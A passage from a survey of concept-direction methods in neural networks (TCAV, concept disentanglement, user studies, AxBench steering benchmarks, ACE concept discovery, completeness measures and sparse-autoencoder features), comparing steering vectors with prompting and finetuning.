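The first term is the model's initial leaning, which they assume steering changes. The second is the evidence from the prompt, such as earlier answers that fit the persona. Suppose the odds of a psychopathic answer start at 1 to 99, and each unit of steering strength multiplies them by 10. The first unit then raises the probability from 1 to 9 percent, and the second raises it to 50 percent. Equal steps in the log odds can look like a sudden change in behaviour.

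In one experiment, researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 example answers for each of five personas and varied the steering strength. When they fitted a predictive model to some strengths and tested it on the others, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. This supports a fairly linear effect of steering strength on the log odds for these yes-or-no questions, although a high correlation is easier to achieve when the probabilities run from near 0 to near 1. The experiment can't show that each vector contains only its persona, because it measures only answers about that persona.

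### Concepts with more than one direction

Some concepts may not have a single direction. Suppose that an image classifier puts nearby cars around (3, 0), distant cars around (−3, 0) and everything else around (0, 0). If both kinds of car are equally common, the difference of means is zero, and no straight line separates cars from the rest. Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar therefore proposed in 2022 to represent a concept as a region of activation space. A region can include both groups of cars, but it doesn't provide a single vector that can be added to any picture's activations to move them into the region.

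Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, argue that even describing concepts by separate regions is too simple, because a network may represent some cars and trucks in the same way. For each image, they fit a vector that separates the object's pixels from the background, using a method similar to Net2Vec's. They then look for clusters among the vectors for a concept and for overlap between concepts.

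They found both clusters within a concept and overlap between concepts in six networks and three photo collections. For example, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped in DETR, an object detector. They also report that a vector trained on as few as 50 to 100 images already averages out the smaller clusters. An ordinary concept set could therefore hide a rare kind of car that the network represents differently.

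However, the clusters may partly reflect the images' backgrounds. Each vector is a set of classifier weights, so the result of Haufe and others applies to it. In the example with stripes and brightness, the concept's direction was (1, 0) and the classifier's weights were (1, −1). If the two activations instead responded to brightness in opposite ways, the covariance would be [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] and the weights would be (1, 1). Sets of images with these two kinds of background would therefore give perpendicular vectors for a concept with only one direction. Mikriukov and colleagues note that their vectors capture the background of each image, which they consider useful for finding biases. Showing that a concept itself has several directions would require placing the same objects on different backgrounds.

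In language models, the clearest exceptions to the idea that each concept has a single direction are concepts with a circular order. In 2024, Joshua Engels and others found that several models represent the days of the week as a circle and the months as another. Intervening on these circles changed the models' answers to questions about dates, which is evidence that the models use them.

On a circle of seven evenly spaced days, each day is about 51 degrees from the next. The vector from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the vector from Thursday to Friday, and the seven vectors from one day to the next add up to zero. Averaging contrast pairs for "one day later" across the week would give a steering vector of zero, although rotating the activations by about 51 degrees would move each day to the next.

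The circle lies in a plane, so two directions are enough to describe it, and a linear probe could still separate weekends from weekdays. These results contradict the claim that every concept has one direction, but not the broader claim that models represent concepts in linear subspaces. The same is true of Li and colleagues' finding that truth takes up several dimensions.

### Making concept directions perpendicular

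Even if each concept has one direction, researchers still have to separate it from the directions of correlated concepts. Zhi Chen and others proposed concept whitening in 2020 to do this during training. A layer decorrelates the activations, gives them equal variance and rotates them so that each chosen concept gets its own axis. Whitening also makes the classifier weights and the difference of means point the same way, because the covariance matrix becomes the identity. But the method produces a different network, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

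Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, leave the network alone and adjust the CAVs. They start from differences of means for all concepts, scale them to length 1 and put them in the rows of a matrix C. They then minimize

L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit their own concepts and I is the identity matrix. The entries of CCᵀ are the cosine similarities between the vectors, so the second term is zero only when all the vectors are perpendicular. The number α sets how much this matters.

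On CelebA's 40 face attributes, the CAVs became almost perfectly perpendicular, and their average ability to separate faces with and without an attribute fell only slightly. "Young" became harder to detect, while "pale skin" became easier. When α was very large, the CAVs were perpendicular but no longer represented their concepts well.

Erogullari and colleagues then used the vectors to edit faces with an image generator. The original necktie vector also added moustaches and glasses, while the adjusted one added mainly a necktie in the examples they show. White had the same problem with smiles and gender, but the adjustment doesn't require balanced photographs.

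They also trained a network to recognize blonde hair from pictures in which 40 percent of the blonde faces and 0.5 percent of the others had a timestamp. A white box appeared in half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Removing the original timestamp direction improved accuracy slightly on pictures with timestamps but lowered it considerably on clean ones. When they removed the adjusted direction instead, the network performed well on both. Projecting out an entangled direction can therefore damage a network's performance, as in the earlier example with rulers and melanoma, and separating the concepts first can reduce the damage.

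But perpendicular vectors are not necessarily correct. Suppose the true directions for beards and moustaches are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the photographs mix the two concepts, so the estimated vectors are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). These have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and turning them apart by equal amounts until they are perpendicular recovers the true directions. Now suppose the network represents the two concepts with similar directions, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is also 0.8, so the penalty would turn them apart in the same way, moving each about 27 degrees away from its true direction.

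Erogullari and colleagues check for such errors by measuring how well each vector separates pictures with the concept from those without it. But Pahde had shown that one vector can separate the pictures better than another and still be further from the concept's true direction. A more direct check would be to change only the beard in a set of pictures and compare the resulting change in activations with the adjusted vector.

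## Comparisons with rival methods in user studies and benchmarks

An imperfect concept direction can still be more useful than the alternatives. For image classifiers, the alternatives are other explanations, such as heat maps and example images, and the test is whether people understand the network better. For language models, the aim is mostly control, so the alternatives are prompting the model or training it further.

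### Heat maps and TCAV

The best-known rival to TCAV is the saliency map, a heat map of how strongly each pixel affects the network's output. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could read these maps correctly. They made two kinds of map for each of two networks from their caption experiment. One network was trained with captions that always matched the picture, and the other with captions that were always random words.

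Fifty people recruited online each judged one network in six tasks, which covered the three classes and both kinds of map. In each task, they looked at four pictures with their maps, then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones.

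However, these participants never saw any TCAV results. Kim and colleagues compared people's readings of the saliency maps with TCAV scores that nobody had to interpret. A second group could have judged the same networks from TCAV scores, but they would only have had to pick the larger of two numbers, so their success would have depended mostly on whether the scores were right. The maps could be simplified in the same way if a program totaled the saliency inside and outside the caption and showed people the two numbers.

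The answers counted as correct are also open to question. For cabs in the network trained on images with reliable captions, participants thought the caption mattered more than the image. Kim and colleagues count this as a mistake because the network could recognize cabs without captions, but it may still have relied on the caption when there was one.

Kim and colleagues also discussed TCAV's results for the retina network with one doctor. For the most severe grade of disease, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors look for and a low score to an irrelevant sign. For mild disease, the score for aneurysms was unexpectedly high, so the doctor said she would like to tell the network to give them less weight.

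The case shows that an expert can turn a TCAV score into a specific suggestion, but nobody tested whether following it would improve the grading, and it might not. A high score means that a small step toward these aneurysms raises the logit for "mild". Removing that effect would make the network less likely to choose "mild" when it detects them, but it was already known to misgrade mild cases as moderate.

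### Predicting a network's answers

To test explanations, Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would classify each of 40 pictures as a zebra. One group received only basic information, such as training examples and the network's overall accuracy. A second group also saw scores for six concepts, including stripes, savannah and horse shape, for the zebra class as a whole. A third group saw all of this and the ICS scores for each picture.

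The group without explanations guessed correctly 69 percent of the time, the group with class-wide scores 65 percent, and the group with both kinds 82 percent. Participants in the third group also agreed with each other more about the network's answers, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.35 for the group without explanations.

Class-wide scores like TCAV's didn't help here. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task favours explanations of single pictures, and that many pictures were borderline cases that even people found hard to label. For example, knowing that stripes matter for zebras in general is little help with a picture of a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

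The improvement from ICS may not mean that participants understood the network better either. ICS measures how much a concept contributed to the output for "zebra", so when that output is close to zero, the scores for all the concepts tend to be close to zero too. For the zebra-donkey cross, every score was zero and the network's answer was "not zebra". A participant could do well by answering "zebra" whenever the scores were large, without considering which concepts they were for. A harder test would have participants predict what the network would do if the stripes were gone, since the scores for the original picture don't directly show that.

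Accuracy rose by 18 percentage points on the pictures the network classified correctly, but by only 6 on the 11 it got wrong, and that smaller rise could be chance. This is a weakness because explanations are most valuable when the network is wrong, though 11 pictures are too few to be sure. Some participants wondered whether the six concepts covered everything that mattered, and whether scores of zero meant that the network would reject the picture.

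Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a different form of explanation, a weighted sum of concepts, on 125 people recruited online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Participants looked at a photograph and ticked the concepts they saw in it from a list. The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts to give a score for each of four scenes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts, and guessed the network's answer from those.

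| Explanation | Concepts recognized (%) | Correct predictions (%) | Median time per picture (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example pictures | | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which the weighted sum gave the network's answer when all the concepts were ticked correctly. A participant who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 percent, so the errors came from people missing concepts or ticking the wrong ones. For the concept groups, the predictions in the table are the scenes with the highest totals, so they don't measure what participants understood about the network.

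Participants shown 8 concepts were 4.8 points more accurate than those shown example pictures. Individual accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 points. If the four groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference would be about 7 points, so the data don't show that either explanation leads to higher accuracy. Participants were faster with the example pictures.

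Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts, largely because of participants' stated preferences. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, along with how often each explanation matched the network, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6 percent chose 64. Participants' accuracy on the prediction task hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts, and nobody tried the task with 64. The study also doesn't test TCAV, which usually presents scores for a few concepts and doesn't require people to find them in a picture.

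Ramaswamy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sunnie Kim and others in which people preferred concept-based explanations to heat maps and examples because they resembled human reasoning. That preference doesn't show that people benefit more from concept-based explanations, and neither of the two prediction studies shows that class-wide concept explanations help people more than a simpler alternative.

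### AxBench

Tests of control in language models don't depend on human understanding, so researchers can run them on a much larger scale. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors with prompting and finetuning (further training) on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used two small open-weight models from Google, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and took activations from two layers of each.

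Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative training texts. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini wrote the positive texts by answering ordinary instructions and including the concept in its answers. The negative texts were Gemma's answers to other instructions.

In the detection task, a method has to rank new texts that contain the concept above those that don't, and its score is the AUROC. Some of the negatives are deliberately hard because they use a word related to the concept in another sense. For the concept of riverbanks, a hard negative could be a text about savings banks.

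In the steering task, the model answers ten instructions while a method tries to bring in the concept. Another language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), follows the instruction (I) and reads as fluent text (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0, so a method can't succeed by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" or by ignoring the concept. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on five of the instructions, and reported its score on the other five.

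The prompting baseline adds a sentence before the instruction. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the added sentence is a request for references to programming, and the instruction is a question about how to make a cake. The table gives averages over both models and all layers. LoRA and LoReFT are finetuning methods that train relatively few parameters. Wu and colleagues tested full finetuning only on 20 concepts in the smaller model.

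| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning | | 0.676 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
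| Word counts | 0.914 | |

In AxBench, prompting was the best way to steer by a wide margin, and its score rose from about 0.71 in the smaller model to 1.07 in the larger one. The best vector method was ReFT-r1, a new method that trains one vector to both detect a concept and steer toward it, but it did slightly worse in the larger model. The difference of means averaged only 0.24, which could come from scoring 1.5 on 16 percent of the answers and 0 on the rest. If prompting keeps improving with size, its lead over vector methods would be even larger in the far bigger models of 2026, but AxBench doesn't test this.

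The difference of means and the linear probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means scored more than twice as high in steering. This result extends Li and colleagues' finding on truthfulness to hundreds of concepts and fits the earlier explanation that classifier weights correct for noise.

Counting words reached 0.914 without using the model's activations, which makes the detection scores less impressive. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training texts and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a difference of means also includes the difference between the two models' writing styles. Since all 500 concepts share the same negative texts, all the vectors probably contain some of this difference. Contrast pairs written by a single author would remove it, so AxBench may underestimate how well a carefully built difference of means can work.

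### The gap between steering and prompting

Later methods have come closer to the performance of prompting by training the vector for its effect on the output instead of computing it from activations. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which trains a vector to make answers with the concept more likely than answers without it when steering toward the concept, and less likely when suppressing it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS beat earlier steering methods trained only to predict the desired text and substantially narrowed the gap to prompting.

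RePS also withstood some attacks that worked against prompting. A user can write a prompt that makes a model ignore an earlier instruction to avoid a subject. A steering vector doesn't depend on the model following an instruction, so it may be the better choice for suppression even where prompting works better on ordinary requests.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains activation steering to imitate the effect of a prompt, and evaluates it on AxBench, on an instruction-following test, and on the persona vectors described earlier. In the persona tests, some methods steered so strongly that the text showed less of the trait and became less coherent.

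A vector trained on outputs, like the optimised sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues, is weaker evidence of how the model represents a concept than a difference of means is. A high steering score doesn't show that the model itself uses that vector to represent the concept.

AxBench also measures only some of what people want from steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that AxBench's concepts are often very specific and are not organized by subject or level of detail, and that its instructions are not designed to test particular concepts. Getting a model to mention a bridge in a recipe is a very different task from keeping it honest under pressure. According to *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), AxBench checks for side effects only through instruction following and fluency. A vector that also made the model less truthful could still score well.

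### Concepts nobody thought to test

TCAV, probes and steering vectors require someone to name a concept and find examples of it. A user who tests only for stripes, dots and zigzags would not learn that a network relies on a watermark. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, call this a severe limit on what such methods can discover. Two of the four researchers, James Wexler and Been Kim, had also worked on TCAV, and the TCAV paper had listed automatic discovery as future work.

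ACE starts with about 50 pictures from one class and cuts each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. The large pieces may contain whole objects and the small ones mostly textures. ACE enlarges each piece to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups pieces with similar activations. It then discards the pieces that fit their group poorly. Each remaining group serves as a concept set, and TCAV measures its importance for the class.

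Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of Inception V3 and asked 30 people to check the resulting groups of image pieces. When shown six pieces, one of which came from a different group, people found the odd one out 99 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for concepts that people had labelled. When asked whether a real group or random pieces from the same class were more meaningful, they chose the real group 95.6 percent of the time.

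People found it harder to agree on a name. On average, 56 percent described a group with the most common word for it or a synonym. For one group, 19 people used "human" or "person" and 8 used "face" or "head". Relying on faces is different from relying on people, and ACE doesn't show which name is right for what the network uses.

The groups did affect the network's predictions. Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from pictures the network had classified correctly, and it then misclassified more than 80 percent of them. They also scattered pieces of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80 percent of these collages correctly.

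ACE also found that the players' jerseys, not the ball, were the most important concept for basketball, which a user might have missed. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48 of them. Schrouff and colleagues later ranked the ball first, but they used ICS and a different network, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

ACE cuts pictures into pieces, which separates stripes from the grass around them and so helps with the entanglement described earlier. But the stripes all come from zebra pictures, so the group of striped pieces may represent zebra skin rather than stripes in general, in which case a high score for the zebra class would be unsurprising. ACE is also limited to concepts that fit in one piece of a picture, which excludes symmetry and the absence of an object. Like TCAV, it relies on the sign of a slope.

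A person still chooses how many groups to sort the image pieces into. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, sorts the pieces of each class into 10 groups by default but lets users change that number. With fewer groups, "wheel" and "window" might merge into "car part".

### Completeness

TCAV scores don't measure how complete a list of concepts is, whether the list comes from a user or from ACE. Ten concepts could all have high scores while the network relies mainly on an eleventh. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes a measure of how much of a network's accuracy a set of concepts can account for.

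They reduce the activations at each position in a layer to one number per concept, which measures how far they point in that concept's direction. Small values count as zero. A small added network then tries to rebuild the layer's full activations from these numbers, and the rest of the original network classifies the result. If A is the original network's accuracy, A₀ the accuracy of guessing and A_c the best accuracy obtained from the concepts alone, then

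completeness = (A_c − A₀) / (A − A₀)

For example, if the network is 90 percent accurate, guessing is 10 percent accurate and the concepts alone reach 70 percent, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75.

Yeh and colleagues give an example in which one missing concept makes the others useless. Suppose a network answers "yes" when a picture contains stripes or dots but not both, and each appears independently in half of the pictures. Knowing only whether a picture has stripes doesn't help predict the network's answer, so stripes alone have a completeness of 0, while stripes and dots together have a completeness of 1.

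TCAV can miss both concepts when a classifier answers "yes" to pictures with stripes or dots but not both. Let the output be a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂, where a₁ is 1 for pictures with stripes and 0 otherwise, and a₂ is defined the same way for dots. The slope in the direction of stripes is 1 − 2a₂, which is 1 for "yes" pictures with stripes and −1 for those with dots. If the two kinds are equally common, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.5, and the score for dots is the same. That score normally indicates no consistent effect, although the output depends entirely on the two concepts.

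A set of concepts can be complete without meaning anything to people. In a layer with 512 channels, almost any 512 directions preserve all the information before small values are set to zero, so a large set of random directions could be nearly complete. To address this, Yeh and colleagues' discovery method searches for a complete set of directions that also point toward groups of similar image parts and away from each other. They report that on artificial images with known concepts, it found the right concepts more reliably than the methods they compared it with.

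They also use Shapley values, from game theory, to divide the completeness score among the concepts. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which the concepts could join the set. In the example, stripes add 0 if they join first and 1 if they join second, so stripes and dots each receive 0.5. ICON instead gives the whole overlap between concepts to the stronger one.

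A low score shows that something is missing but not what. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that users respond by labelling further concepts that might be relevant. They are then guessing again, but they can now check whether each new guess improved the score.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the closest counterpart to ACE in language models. They rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. For an activation vector x, an SAE computes how active each feature is and then rebuilds x from the active ones:

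z = σ(x W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec

Here σ sets weak activity to zero, and each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training keeps x̂ close to x while limiting how many features are active at once. It uses no concept set or labels, so an SAE can contain features for concepts that no researcher thought to look for.

The two matrices correspond to the two kinds of concept direction discussed earlier. The columns of W_enc detect features, like a probe's weights, while the rows of W_dec describe how a feature changes the activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites Haufe et al. (2014) as a reason to use the rows of W_dec as concept directions.

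The 500 concepts in AxBench came from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically generated labels for SAE features, which have no names at first. Features chosen by label detected the concepts poorly, with an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used their labelled training texts to choose the feature that best detected each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.917. The SAEs evidently contained better features for detecting the concepts than those chosen by label, but finding them required examples of each concept.

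Choosing features this way didn't improve steering; the score went from 0.165 to 0.157. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) offers an explanation. Most features either respond clearly to a concept in the input or clearly affect the output, and only a few do both. The paper selects features by their effect on the output and reports steering scores nearly three times AxBench's. In one layer of the larger Gemma model, SAE features then scored highest among the methods that intervene on activations, and in the other layer they reached 90.7 percent of the highest score. Filtering can also raise an average by dropping the concepts a method handles badly, so a fair comparison has to score every method on the concepts that remain.

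Jørgensen and Hansen went back to labels written by people, using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They looked for features that were active on a large share of the words in posts with a given tag and on few words in other posts. After dropping rare tags and features with little effect on the output, they kept the 50 best matches.

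They steered the larger Gemma model by fixing a feature's activity at a chosen value α. If its normal activity is z and its direction is d, this is the same as

x′ = x + (α − z) d

so inputs that already contain much of the feature receive a smaller push. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it averaged about 0.6 on this model. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported, so the change in procedure alone doesn't explain the improvement.

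This doesn't show that SAEs match finetuning, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's scores from AxBench, which used Neuronpedia's more awkward concepts, and didn't train it on the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher with these simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Prompting remained ahead of the SAE features overall, though the gap in how well answers included the concept mostly disappeared.

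The automatic judge is another source of uncertainty. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the label but that the judge scored zero for the concept. In a small trial, Danish students gave some aspects higher ratings than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge's scores were biased towards any one steering method.

The successful features came from a dictionary of about 131,000, from which the procedure kept at most 50 matches per forum and layer. It could only keep features that matched a tag written by a Stack Exchange user. Training a different SAE may also change which features are available, since SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, according to a 2026 result by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that Jørgensen and Hansen cite. SAEs remove the need to choose a concept before computing its direction, but Jørgensen and Hansen still needed people's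 tags to decide which directions to use and what to call them.
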